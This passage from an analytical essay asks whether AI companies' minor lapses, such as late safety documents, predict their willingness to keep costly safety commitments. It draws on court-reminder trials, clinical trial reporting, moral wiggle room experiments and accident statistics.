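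The argument is more worrying when a threshold has few other safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-organised company misses 10% of its small duties and fails to notice 2% of threshold crossings, while a disorganised one misses 50% of its duties and fails to notice 10% of crossings. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one lapse should put the chance that the company is disorganised at 83%. The chance that the company will overlook a crossing rises by nearly half, from 6% to almost 9%. That increase matters a great deal if overlooking a crossing could lead to disaster, but the company will still probably notice, because even a disorganised one notices most crossings.

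The usual illustration of the checklist argument is a clause in Van Halen's contracts from the early 1980s, which required concert venues to provide M&M's backstage with all the brown ones removed. The band travelled with nine trucks of equipment where three was normal, and a venue that ignored the contract's technical requirements could put people in danger. Snopes' *Did Van Halen's Concert Contract Require the Removal of Brown M&Ms?* (2001) quotes the memoir of the singer, David Lee Roth, according to which the clause was a test, and a brown M&M meant that the venue had not read the contract and the band should check the whole production. At a university in Pueblo, Colorado, Roth found brown M&M's, and the stage sank through a new floor and did $80,000 in damage.

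The story's logic is sound if one person reads the whole contract. But Roth said that a brown M&M "guaranteed" a technical error, and one sunken floor can't establish that. Nobody seems to have recorded how often the bowl was wrong but the stage was fine, or how often the bowl was right but the stage was not, and a likelihood ratio would require both.

Doug Mack doubts that the brown M&M's clause was a safety test. In Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Van Halen Demand Concert Venues Remove Brown M&M’s*, he quotes another writer's objection that the person who makes the sandwiches is not the electrician. The contract was 53 pages long, and the caterers may never have seen the technical pages. This is the separate-processes objection, and it applies to AI companies too. If a communications team publishes the model card and a few executives decide whether to withhold a model, a late card is evidence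 about the communications team. If the same safety staff write the card, run the tests and advise the executives, a late card is stronger evidence about how the company would handle the decision to withhold a model.

Mack also points out that newspapers were joking about the M&M's by 1980, after which any venue could pass the test without reading the contract. *It only works if you don't tell them* (2010), a blog post on the clause, adds that a famous clause measures only whether a venue will put up with silly demands. Publication deadlines for AI safety documents are equally well known, because journalists and campaigners check them. A company that meets one may only have learned what outsiders look at. The publicity also makes a missed deadline harder to excuse. Roth would have worried more about a venue that had heard about the M&M's and still left the brown ones in the bowl than about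 a venue that had never heard of them.

According to Roth, the band treated a brown M&M as a reason to inspect the stage, not as proof that it was unsafe. Outsiders can seldom inspect an AI company this way, so they are tempted to infer more from a small lapse than it supports.

### What attention does not settle

If the checklist argument is wrong, and a company that forgets documents would still notice every threshold, the inattention argument has a larger gap, because a company can pay attention to a decision and still break its promise.

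To honour a threshold, a company has to notice that its model has crossed it and then choose to comply despite the sacrifice. The chance of both is the chance of noticing multiplied by the chance of complying once it has noticed. Suppose two companies each have a 60% chance of noticing that a minor document is due, but a 99% chance of noticing a crossed threshold because the decision is more important. If one would then choose to comply nine times out of ten, it honours the threshold 89% of the time, compared with 10% for the other if it would comply one time in ten. Both could have the same record of innocently late paperwork, because those lapses came from failing to notice and give no information about whether a company would choose to comply.

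The truck drivers show what can happen when people notice a rule and have a reason to break it. Independent drivers intentionally exceeded their legal hours 34% more often when prices were at their highest than when they were at their lowest. They knew about the limit, so more attention to it would not have helped. Drivers who worked for large companies and drove company trucks did not respond to prices. Scott and Nyaga had expected such a difference because large firms restrict what their drivers can decide. At an AI company, the executives who decide whether to withhold a model are in some ways more like the independent drivers. They have a lot of discretion and may gain a good deal from a release, so their conduct probably depends more on whether a board, a regulator or a court can restrain them than on how carefully they think.

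Executives who study a commitment closely may also find a way around it, either by interpreting it more narrowly or by rewriting it before the company reaches the threshold. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic's rewritten framework contains soft commitments and aspirational goals but no hard commitments. If that is right, the company could carefully consider a dangerous model and still release it without breaking a binding promise.

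The competing-attention reading does raise the chance of K, to 62.5%, but only by assuming that the companies with late documents tend to be the ones working hardest on risk, and that those companies would honour a threshold. An observer with direct evidence of that work would have some reason to think better of the company even if its documents were on time. Without such evidence, a plea of inattention can at most stop the lapse from counting against the company. Someone who gave the company a 30% chance of honouring a costly threshold, and who then accepts that its late model card was an honest oversight, should still give it 30%.

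## Experiments with reminders and with chosen ignorance

Experiments with reminders can help distinguish forgetting a duty from deciding to skip it. Researchers take a large group of people with the same duty, remind some at random, and check whether those people fulfil it more often than the rest.

A reminder that only gives the date should make no difference to someone who has decided to skip a duty, because they already know about it. If reminded people comply more often, some of the lapses in the other group were not settled decisions. For example, if 40 out of 100 people miss an appointment without a reminder and 30 out of 100 miss it with one, at least a quarter of the original lapses had a cause that a message could remove. Some of the remaining 30 people may have decided to stay away, but others may not have read the message or may have had no way of getting there. A reminder experiment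 can give a minimum for the share of lapses caused by inattention, but it can't prove that the rest were strategic.

### Missed court dates in New York

Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who miss court dates. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) studied New Yorkers who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. They had to appear in court 60 to 90 days later, and about 40% did not. Missing the date leads to an arrest warrant and can bring a $250 fine and up to 15 days in jail, so people seem unlikely to forget it.

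The old summons form gave a lot of space to the offence and to details like the defendant's height and hair color. The court date was near the bottom, and the warning about a warrant was on the back. The researchers worked with the city to move the date and place to the top and the warning to the front. Officers switched to the new form at different times in 2016, mostly as they used up their old pads, so the researchers could compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. The new form cut the share of people who missed their court date by 6.2 percentage points from 47%, a drop of about 13%, even though the penalty did not change.

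In a separate test, 725 New York residents imagined receiving a summons, looked at one of the two forms and then did a word puzzle. Afterwards, 38% of those who saw the new form could identify the court date, compared with 19% of those who saw the old one. The new form also made people more likely to remember the warrant, so it may have worked partly by making the penalty clearer.

The researchers then tested text messages on 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Of those who received no texts, 37.9% missed court. The others received three texts, sent seven days, three days and one day before the court date, and their rate of missed court dates was on average 8 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a fifth. Everyone in this experiment already had the new form, so if both effects applied to the same people, the form and the texts together would prevent roughly 31%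 of missed dates.

The texts came in three versions. One warned of an arrest warrant and cut missed dates by 8.9 points. Another mentioned no penalty but suggested setting an alarm and looking up directions, and it cut them by 6 points. A combination of the two cut them by 9.9 points. The texts therefore had most of their benefit even without a threat.

Fishbane and colleagues also cite evidence from a reduced penalty. In 2017 New York made many minor offences eligible for a civil summons, which does not lead to a warrant if the person misses court. People who had been weighing the trouble of attending against the risk of arrest should have started to miss court more often, but the rate did not rise significantly. Anyone who hadn't heard about the change could not have responded to it, but those people were not weighing the consequences very carefully either.

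### Seeing intent in other people's lapses

Fishbane and colleagues asked 301 people online about five lapses, including missing court, leaving a bill unpaid and missing a doctor's appointment. Participants rated missing court as slightly more likely to be deliberate than the other lapses (5.17 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale) and less likely to be due to forgetting. For missing court, 43% preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to heavier penalties, compared with 65% for the other lapses.

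Another 304 people chose a policy for missed court dates. Some first wrote one reason why a person might skip court on purpose. This made almost no difference to their choice, which suggests that they already thought of missed dates as deliberate. Others first wrote one reason why a person might miss court by accident. Of these, 82% supported reminders or clearer forms, compared with 63% of people who wrote nothing.

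Of 145 criminal justice professionals, most of them prosecutors, 89% favored reminders or clearer forms. Fishbane and colleagues conclude that professionals see missed court dates as less intentional than laypeople do. But they inferred this from the policies the professionals chose and did not ask them to rate intent. The professionals also volunteered through email lists, so they may have favored reform more than their colleagues did.

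The laypeople may still have been right, since the texts prevented only about a fifth of missed dates and most of the rest could have been deliberate. But people who deal with defendants every day were readier to try a reminder than people who had only read about the problem, and they included prosecutors, who have little reason to make excuses for defendants. Someone judging a company's late document could borrow the writing exercise and think of one innocent reason before deciding what the lapse means. That reason shouldn't settle the question, because a company may gain from its lapse in a way that a defendant with a warrant does not.

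### Later court experiments

Emanuel and Ho (2022), in *Tripping through Hoops*, ran a larger experiment with 31,372 people who had traffic, municipal or minor criminal cases in one American county. Without reminders, 21% missed their first hearing. Texts sent 14, 7 and 1 days beforehand cut that rate by 39%, almost twice the proportional reduction in New York.

The reminders also explained that people could reschedule, pay in instalments or use free childcare at the court. In the cases where a missed date led to a warrant, about half of the improvement came from people who rescheduled. Some defendants may have known the date but not that they could change it, which is a different kind of ignorance from forgetting.

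Half of the people who got reminders could also text questions to court staff. This made them more likely to reschedule but did not reduce missed dates any further. Emanuel and Ho suggest that flexible arrangements could not remove the remaining obstacles. A hearing could take four hours plus travel, and some defendants would lose their jobs for missing work or could not afford the fine. People who miss court for these reasons do so knowingly but not cynically.

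In the less serious traffic cases, the texts worked 3.4 points better on people who had missed a court date before. This gives some reason to doubt that limited attention explains a first lapse better than a fifth. A person may lapse repeatedly because they are bad at keeping track and have never had help with it. A company has less excuse, because it can build its own reminders, and the texts cost about ten cents per defendant.

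Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, tested text message reminders on 5,709 clients of a public defender's office in California, some of whom faced serious charges. At the first court date, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of the clients who got no reminders and 9.7% of those who did. The share jailed because of a missed date was 6.6% without reminders and 5.2% with them.

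Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list three earlier trials of reminders that found no statistically significant effect. In one of them, with 946 defendants, the people who got texts received slightly more warrants. The other two found reductions of 2 percentage points from 13% and 6 points from 50%. Some of these trials were probably too small to detect a modest benefit, so they don't contradict the larger ones, but they are a reason not to expect reminders to work everywhere.

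Evidence is also mixed on whether reminders help most when people have a lot on their minds, as theories of limited attention suggest. In New York, the texts cut missed dates by 12.5 points in the poorest fifth of neighborhoods and by 6.4 points elsewhere. Fishbane and colleagues think money worries may leave people with less attention to spare. Emanuel and Ho found no such difference between richer and poorer areas.

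### Overdue results from clinical trials

Reporting the results of medical research is more like publishing a document than turning up in court is. Under a 2007 US law, the people responsible for certain clinical trials must post a summary of the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Many don't, even though the law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day.

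Maruani and colleagues tested a reminder of this duty in an experiment that the medical journal BMJ published in 2014. The sample was 379 trials of treatments, each with at least one site in the United States and no posted results, according to *Posting of Basic Results of Clinical Trials (REGIST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the experiment's registry entry. The researchers emailed the people responsible for a random selection of these trials. The email looked like a survey asking why they had not posted results, and the researchers sent a similar one a week later (Syfrah, 2012).

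After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had posted results, compared with 13% of the others, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014). After six months, the figures were 24% and 14%. If the groups were the same size, the three-month gap could easily be due to chance, but the six-month gap probably is not. The researchers had planned the three-month comparison as their main one, so the evidence is a little weaker than the six-month figures alone suggest.

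The table compares this result with the court experiments. The last column is the share of lapses that disappeared with a reminder.

| Experiment | Lapses without a reminder | Lapses with a reminder | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbane and colleagues, missed court dates | 37.9% | 29.9% | 21% |
| Emanuel and Ho, missed court dates | 21% | 13% | 39% |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, warrants for missed dates | 12.1% | 9.7% | 20% |
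| Maruani and colleagues, results still unposted at six months | 86% | 76% | 12% |

The emails about trial results removed the smallest share of lapses, and three-quarters of the trials they covered still had no posted results six months later. More of these lapses may have been deliberate, but posting results also takes more work than attending a hearing, and some of the emails may have gone to old addresses. The researchers also chose trials whose results were already at least several months overdue, so the sample left out anyone who had missed the deadline by a few weeks and then remembered it.

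The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has since sent reminders on a much larger scale, contacting more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March 2026, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data*. By the agency's count, 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covered had no results on the website. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavourable clinical trial results" rather than of forgetting to report them. The agency presented the messages as a chance to comply before it considered taking action. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters of noncompliance to two drug companies in October.

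European regulators have had more time to see whether reminders work. The European Medicines Agency began sending monthly reminders about missing results in September 2018, according to TranspariMED's *European regulators fire warning shot over 5,855 missing clinical trial results* (2019). *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center* puts the share of trials with results on the European register at 50% in 2018 and 84% later. That is a much bigger change than Maruani and colleagues found, but campaigners were also tracking the missing results in public, so nobody can say how much of it the reminders caused. The improvement may not have carried over to new rules. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, describes a study in which half of European medicine trials were violating a newer transparency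 law.

### Reminded or watched?

A reminder can also show people that somebody is watching them. The emails about overdue trials asked why the results were missing, so the recipients learned that someone had noticed. A purely strategic organisation could respond to such an email even if it had forgotten nothing. The company in the earlier example, which skipped a $20,000 report because it expected to lose only $10,000 by doing so, would write the report if an email tripled its estimate of the chance of bad publicity.

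The timing of a message helps to separate the two effects. The court texts arrived before the hearing, so they could not have been a sign that someone had noticed a lapse. But they came from an official source and may have made the court seem more alert than people had assumed.

In New York, texts that suggested making a plan worked without mentioning punishment. Texts that warned of punishment worked somewhat better, perhaps because they frightened people or because some people hadn't known about the warrant. Those who hadn't known were missing information, so they couldn't have been weighing the penalty before.

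A German register of medical studies ran a similar comparison on 756 entries that researchers had started but not finished. For some entries, it emailed the researchers about the negative consequences of not registering a study. For others it sent an encouraging email, and for the rest it sent none. After five weeks, registration was complete for 11% of the entries whose researchers were emailed and 4% of the rest, according to *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*.

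TranspariMED's *New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration* reports that the encouraging email led to more registrations than the email about consequences, though the difference could easily have been chance. If fear were the main reason for responding, the email about consequences should have done better, but with only about 250 entries in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the warning. The register had also been sending automatic reminders for years, so many of these researchers had probably ignored several messages already, and forgetting can't have been their only difficulty.

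A better experiment would have four groups. One would get a plain reminder of the deadline from a source with no power to punish, such as a colleague or a calendar program. Another would get a message that outsiders were monitoring the organisation's conduct, with no mention of the deadline. A third would get both messages and the fourth neither. If the reminder reduced lapses by itself, the lapses came at least partly from inattention. If only the monitoring message reduced them, strategic neglect would be more likely. The experiment would not separate the two causes perfectly, because news of monitoring may also prompt inattentive people to check what is due. Researchers could adapt this design for AI companies.

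### Choosing not to know

Even a perfectly private reminder might not distinguish people who had innocently forgotten a duty from people who had been avoiding the thought of it, because it would work on the first group and might also work on the second. Economists have studied this avoidance, called motivated inattention, in experiments where people can turn down free information.

The best-known design comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One person chooses between two payments for themselves and a stranger. In the open version, one option pays the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other pays them $5 each. About 74% of choosers took the equal split.

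In the hidden version, the choosers could still see that they would get $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. The choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the $6 option left the stranger with $1, only 38% chose the equal split. Apparently, many people were willing to be fair if they knew the consequences, but were also willing not to find out.

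*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original work, confirmed its findings in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues published a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 6,531 participants. When participants could avoid the information, 40% did so on average, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically.

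The effort of attention does not explain this very well, because a single click takes hardly any. Anyone who cared about the stranger, and would have acted on the answer, should have clicked. Some of those who didn't may not have cared, and so had no reason to click, but such people are too few to account for the whole drop from 74% to 38%. Only about a quarter of choosers took the $6 in the open version, when they could see the harm.

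So if a company publishes an overdue report as soon as somebody mentions it, the lapse was probably not a settled decision, but it may not have been innocent either. A manager may have half-suspected that the report was due and avoided asking, because the answer would have meant extra work during a launch. The reminder takes away the excuse of not knowing, much as the open version of the game does.

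One way to detect motivated inattention is to check whether the lapses are convenient. A forgetful researcher should lose track of good results about as often as bad ones. The FDA says that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results, which makes drug development look more successful than it is. If so, forgetting is not the whole explanation, though some results may go unreported because a team loses interest or breaks up after a disappointing trial. Similarly, a merely disorganised AI company would be late with reassuring safety results as often as with embarrassing ones.

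Motivated inattention is more worrying than ordinary forgetting as a sign of how a company will act when safety requires an expensive decision, such as withholding a model. The company may face that decision only if it first runs the tests that show the danger. The more expensive it would be to withhold the model, the stronger the temptation to skip those tests or run only the ones likely to give reassuring results.

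### From individuals to companies

The court experiments show that even a serious penalty does not guarantee that people will remember a duty, and this lesson applies to companies too. An observer therefore can't infer that a company broke a promise on purpose just because the promise was important. The size of the effects may not carry over, because most defendants have to remember the date themselves, while a frontier developer has lawyers, project managers and shared calendars. If ten employees all knew about a deadline and each had an independent 40% chance of forgetting it, all ten would forget only about once in 10,000 times. In practice the chances are not independent, since each employee may assume that somebody else is dealing with the deadline.

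A failed reminder is also harder to interpret when it is sent to a company. A text about a court date goes straight to the person who has to attend, but an email to a company may reach a press officer who doesn't know who writes the safety reports. If the company stays silent, it may have decided not to comply, or the message may never have reached the right person. The clinical trial experiment is closer to this situation, but either a company or an individual researcher may be responsible for a trial, and the overall figures do not separate the two.

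Companies have more ways to avoid knowledge than a laboratory participant with a button on a screen. An executive can leave a question off the agenda, or hint that bad news is unwelcome, and then truthfully say that nobody raised the matter. Colleagues can also make it easier not to see a problem. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a philosophical paper on these experiments, argues that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it. But a company may also employ people to find uncomfortable facts, and the laboratory participants had nobody doing that.

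None of these experiments tested whether the people who responded to a reminder would also keep a promise that required a large sacrifice, so their results cannot be used to estimate a likelihood ratio for a small lapse.

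## Field data on missed duties in other organisations

Field data on which organisations miss duties, and when, can help explain why they miss them. If organisations skip a duty to hide something, lapses should be most common among those with the most to hide. If they lack time or a good routine, lapses should be most common where staff are overstretched or nobody is clearly in charge. But organisations don't end up in these circumstances at random, so a pattern can often have more than one explanation.

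### Who posts clinical trial results

Much of the evidence concerns the duty studied in the BMJ email trial, which is to post medical results on a public register within a year. Anderson and colleagues checked 13,327 trials that should have reported to ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 13.4% met the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* (2015). The rate was 17% for industry trials, 8.1% for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 5.7% for other government and academic trials.

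Drug companies had the best record of posting results, though they usually have much more money at stake than universities if a trial makes a product look bad. If concealment were the main reason for missing results, companies should have had the worst record. The gap between industry and the NIH narrowed with time. Within five years, 41.5% of industry trials and 38.9% of NIH trials had posted results, so many of the NIH's researchers were slow rather than unwilling. But about 60% of trials in both groups still had no results on the register after five years, which is hard to explain by slowness.

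The gap between companies and universities was even wider in Europe. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials where they were due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11%. The sponsors with the most trials had posted 77.9% of their results, and those with the fewest had posted 18.4%.

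Large sponsors have more deadlines to remember than small ones, so the number of duties can't cause most of these lapses. Large sponsors can afford to have somebody track the deadlines. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that universities and small sponsors may not know about the duty, or may have no procedure for flagging a missed deadline. It may also be unclear who should act, because the law makes the sponsor responsible but in practice the work falls to the lead researcher or administrative staff, who may have changed jobs or retired since the trial ended.

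Johns Hopkins School of Medicine tackled this problem in June 2016 with a programme to educate its researchers and update its policy. *Johns Hopkins School of Medicine ClinicalTrials.gov Program challenges and successes* (Keyes, Atri and Nuamah, 2018) reports that the school's overdue results fell from 111 to 9, even though its total number of registered studies grew. Researchers determined to hide bad results would probably not have posted them because of a training programme. However, the school also faced possible fines and the loss of grants, so fear may have contributed to the fall.

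Many other institutions had done less. A survey published in 2018 found that only 35% of American academic organisations had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A researcher at a university without a policy might innocently forget a deadline, but the reporting law dated from 2007, so the university's leaders had had about a decade to notice that researchers were forgetting deadlines.

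The companies' better record also has a strategic explanation. They need a regulator's approval to sell their products, so they have more reason than universities do to stay on good terms with it. An academic may know about the duty and decide it isn't worth an afternoon's work, especially since the US government did not set out how it would deal with breaches until 2016. The difference between sponsors is therefore good evidence against concealment as the main cause, but much weaker evidence against strategic neglect.

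Reporting has since improved. According to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that 1,722 of 4,209 American trials, or 41%, had met the one-year deadline, and that industry again did better than government funders. The rise from 13.4% is only a rough guide to how much behavior changed, because these trials were a different kind of sample from Anderson's and the rules had become clearer.

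Comparing the same universities at different times is more convincing. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives the share of trials finishing in 2007–2010 and in 2014–2017 that had results on the register within two years. The share rose from 3% to 39% at Stanford and from 6% to 30% at UCLA. At the University of California, San Francisco, it rose only from 16% to 22%, which could have been chance.

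Recent figures still show industry reporting results far more often than other sponsors in some places. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* found results for 48% of completed industry trials and 4% of other completed trials, though American law may not have required results from many of them. But *Trends in mental health clinical research*, which covers 2,197 trials, found that industry's odds of reporting results were 30% lower than those of US government funders, after adjusting for differences such as the type of treatment.

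### Which results go missing

Concealment may still be a cause, even if it isn't the main one. Studies with statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce, are more likely to appear in a journal. *Extent of Non-Publication in Cohorts of Studies Approved by Research Ethics Committees* (2014), a review of earlier research, reported that their odds of appearing (the chance that a study appears divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 2.8 times as high as those of other studies. If 40% of studies without a significant result appeared, for example, 65% of studies with one would.

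This is a large difference, but it leaves most of the missing studies unexplained. Suppose there are 100 studies of each kind. At the percentages above, 35 of the significant studies and 60 of the others are never published. If results made no difference, only 35 of the others would be missing. That is 25 fewer, or about a quarter of the 95 missing studies. Even if all 25 were deliberately withheld, the other 70 went unpublished for some other reason.

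The difference can arise without anyone burying a result. Journal editors may prefer striking findings, and researchers may not bother to submit dull ones. According to *Fate of Clinical Research Studies after Ethical Approval*, the main reasons for not publishing include lack of time, low priority and results that did not seem important enough. A researcher who never writes up a disappointing trial may truthfully say they were too busy, yet might have found time to write up a successful one. That would be motivated inattention rather than a plan to deceive.

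A public register is a cleaner test than a journal because sponsors don't need an editor's approval to post results. On the European register, the odds of having results were about half as high for trials that stopped early as for other trials. Some trials stop because the treatment isn't working, which a sponsor might want to hide. Others stop because they can't recruit enough patients, and then the team breaks up and nobody is left to post the results.

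Goldacre and colleagues also took a random sample of 100 trials with no results on the register and searched by hand for results published elsewhere. They found results for 46 in journals and for 5 in other places. A sponsor that has published its findings in a journal is hardly keeping them secret, so about half of these lapses look like neglect of the register. But the register requires information that journal articles often leave out, including full details of side effects, so a sponsor could publish an article and still hide something.

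Drug companies have a much better record of completing studies after a drug is approved, even though these cost far more than posting a summary. The FDA may require the studies when it approves a drug, or the company may promise to do them. Companies completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs with such duties, and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026).

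So an industry can keep an expensive promise more reliably than a cheap one, which is what we would expect if the case for discounting small lapses is right. But the regulator ties each of these studies to a particular drug, and the company has a product on the market to protect. The good record may be due as much to this pressure as to the attention that big decisions get. The companies also had to pay for a study, which is different from giving up a profitable product.

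### Hand washing over a hospital shift

Trial sponsors differ in so many ways that researchers can't easily isolate the effect of being busy. In a hospital, they can follow the same people from the start of a shift to the end. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) did this in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*. They followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, covering more than 13.7 million opportunities for hand cleaning. Units on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read the workers' electronic badges, according to Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift study finds*. About two-thirds of the caregivers were nurses.

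Dai and colleagues found that hospital caregivers cleaned their hands on about 43% of the occasions when they should have in the first hour of work, and on about 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift. They estimated the average decline at 8.7 percentage points. The decline was steeper when work was more intense and when caregivers had worked longer hours the previous week. Compliance recovered after longer breaks between shifts.

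Fixed indifference to hygiene can't explain the decline, because people don't usually stop caring about infection within a day. Ignorance of the rule can't explain it either. The simplest explanation is that people miss small, repetitive duties when they are tired or busy, even when those duties matter. A milder form of strategic neglect is still possible, because a tired nurse may remember the rule and decide that another trip to the dispenser is too much trouble.

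The decline is small compared with the overall failure rate, though. Fresh staff missed 57% of their opportunities and staff in the last hour of a shift missed 65%, so the strain of the shift accounts for only about one in eight of the last-hour misses. An AI company that blames a late document on a hectic month should therefore be able to show that it is usually on time in quiet months.

The study also doesn't show that attention moved from hand washing to something more important. Dai and colleagues based their prediction on fatigue, and they measured hand washing, not the quality of other care. If staff were dividing a fixed amount of attention, other care might improve as hygiene suffered, but if they were tired, both might get worse. If an AI company's safety team is exhausted, its late paperwork could be a sign that its risk assessments are getting worse too.

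### Companies that report their own violations

How an organisation reacts when it discovers a lapse may be more informative than the lapse. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under its Audit Policy, has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. Many of these violations are paperwork failures, such as not labelling hazardous materials properly. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

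In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether facilities that used the programme behaved better afterwards. They compared 688 facilities that had reported themselves with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. The outcome was the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, from events such as a ruptured tank.

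Releases fell by 20% at the facilities that had reported themselves, relative to the others. The improvement came mainly from facilities with no recent citations for violations, where releases fell by 23%. At facilities with a worse record, releases fell by 7%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The difference between the two groups is uncertain, since chance would produce one that large about 6% of the time. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that companies that reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance.

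The managers who came forward may already have been planning to clean up, and matching on past records can't rule that out. The facilities also reported their own release figures. But a facility that has just started checking itself more carefully would probably record more of its accidents, in which case the true improvement would be larger than 20%.

Toffel and Short think a confession is informative because it is risky. A company with a lot to hide would be reluctant to attract a regulator's attention, whereas almost any company can adopt a code of conduct. EPA inspectors disagreed about how to interpret a confession. One told the researchers that it would make a facility seem less suspicious. Another said it would make the facility seem more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others. In practice, inspectors visited facilities with clean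 records 23% less often after a confession but did not reduce their visits to the others.

An AI company that discloses its own missed deadline first therefore deserves a little more trust than one that waits until a journalist asks, at least if its record is otherwise good. The extra trust should mostly concern carelessness, since tanks usually rupture because of poor maintenance.

### Minor accidents and deaths

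The evidence so far gives no reason to think that small lapses are a good sign in themselves, but some accident statistics seem to give one. *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that the rates of fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction and manufacturing moved in opposite directions from 1977 to 1991, though the relationship was statistically significant only in construction. If minor accidents are like late documents and deaths are like a failure to withhold a dangerous model, this seems to support the claim that careful companies have more small lapses.

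However, the study compared years, not companies, so it doesn't show that the builders with the most minor accidents had the fewest deaths. With only 15 years of data, two rates can easily move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons. Saloniemi and Oksanen took their findings as support for the idea that different types of accident have different causes. If that is right, minor accidents are not evidence of either a higher or a lower risk of deaths.

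They also warned that figures for non-fatal accidents depend partly on how people record them. A death is very hard to leave out of the statistics, but a sprained wrist appears only if somebody reports it. If dangerous workplaces also discourage reporting, the official figures can reverse the true relationship, as in this invented example.

| Company | Actual minor injuries | Share reported | Recorded minor injuries | Deaths |
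|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 90% | 90 | 1 |
| Careless | 200 | 30% | 60 | 2 |

The careless company has twice as many injuries of both kinds, but the share of minor injuries that workers report falls to a third, so its records show fewer of them. Anyone who relied on the records would think that minor injuries protect people from death. This reversal happens whenever reporting falls by a larger factor than injuries rise.

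The same thing could happen from year to year. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that the death rate in Finnish construction rose when building work declined. In a slump, workers who fear for their jobs may not report small injuries, so recorded minor accidents would fall while the death rate rose. This is a guess, because the study did not count unreported injuries.

There is also some reason to doubt it. In Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024), an analyst of Finnish accident data says the country's insurance system records all accidents at work, which is rare internationally. But the system may have been less complete in the 1980s, and even a good one can miss injuries that workers never mention.

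Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found another negative relationship among major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. Their article *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compares each airline's rate of non-fatal events with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. Correlations range from −1, where one measure always falls as the other rises, to 1, where the two rise together perfectly. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have slightly lower death rates.

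These correlations are weak. Even the strongest, −0.34, would account for only about 12% of the variation in death rates between airlines. It would also need a sample of about 34 airlines to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the United States had far fewer major jet airlines than that.

Fatal crashes were so rare that the differences between airlines' death rates may have been luck. The seven large airlines that Barnett and Wang examined had 15 accidents in which passengers died in the decade from 1987, some of them at airlines that closed during that time. USAir's death rate was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the death rates mostly reflect luck, no record of minor incidents could predict them, even if it showed how careful an airline was.

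Under-reporting is a less convincing explanation here than in construction. The negative correlation was weakest for minor incidents, but under-reporting should make it strongest for them, because an airline can hide a minor incident more easily than a serious accident.

How the events are classified may explain more. Suppose two airlines each have ten serious accidents, but one is better at getting passengers out alive. That airline will have more non-fatal accidents and fewer fatal ones, so the two rates will move in opposite directions even though the total is the same. This effect should be strongest for serious accidents, where survival is most in doubt, and the correlations follow that order. With so few airlines, though, the order could also be due to chance.

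Reporting may matter more for changes over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major American airlines doubled, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. If part of the increase came from crews reporting problems they had once ignored, the higher rate could have been a sign of better safety work.

Barnett and Wang concluded that minor incidents do not help measure an airline's current safety, though safety staff should still learn from every one. They did not conclude that such incidents make an airline safer. The study of American mines, which had far more data, found weak but not negative links between injuries and later deaths. The accident statistics therefore support caution about treating small failures as a warning, but they give very little support to treating them as a good sign.

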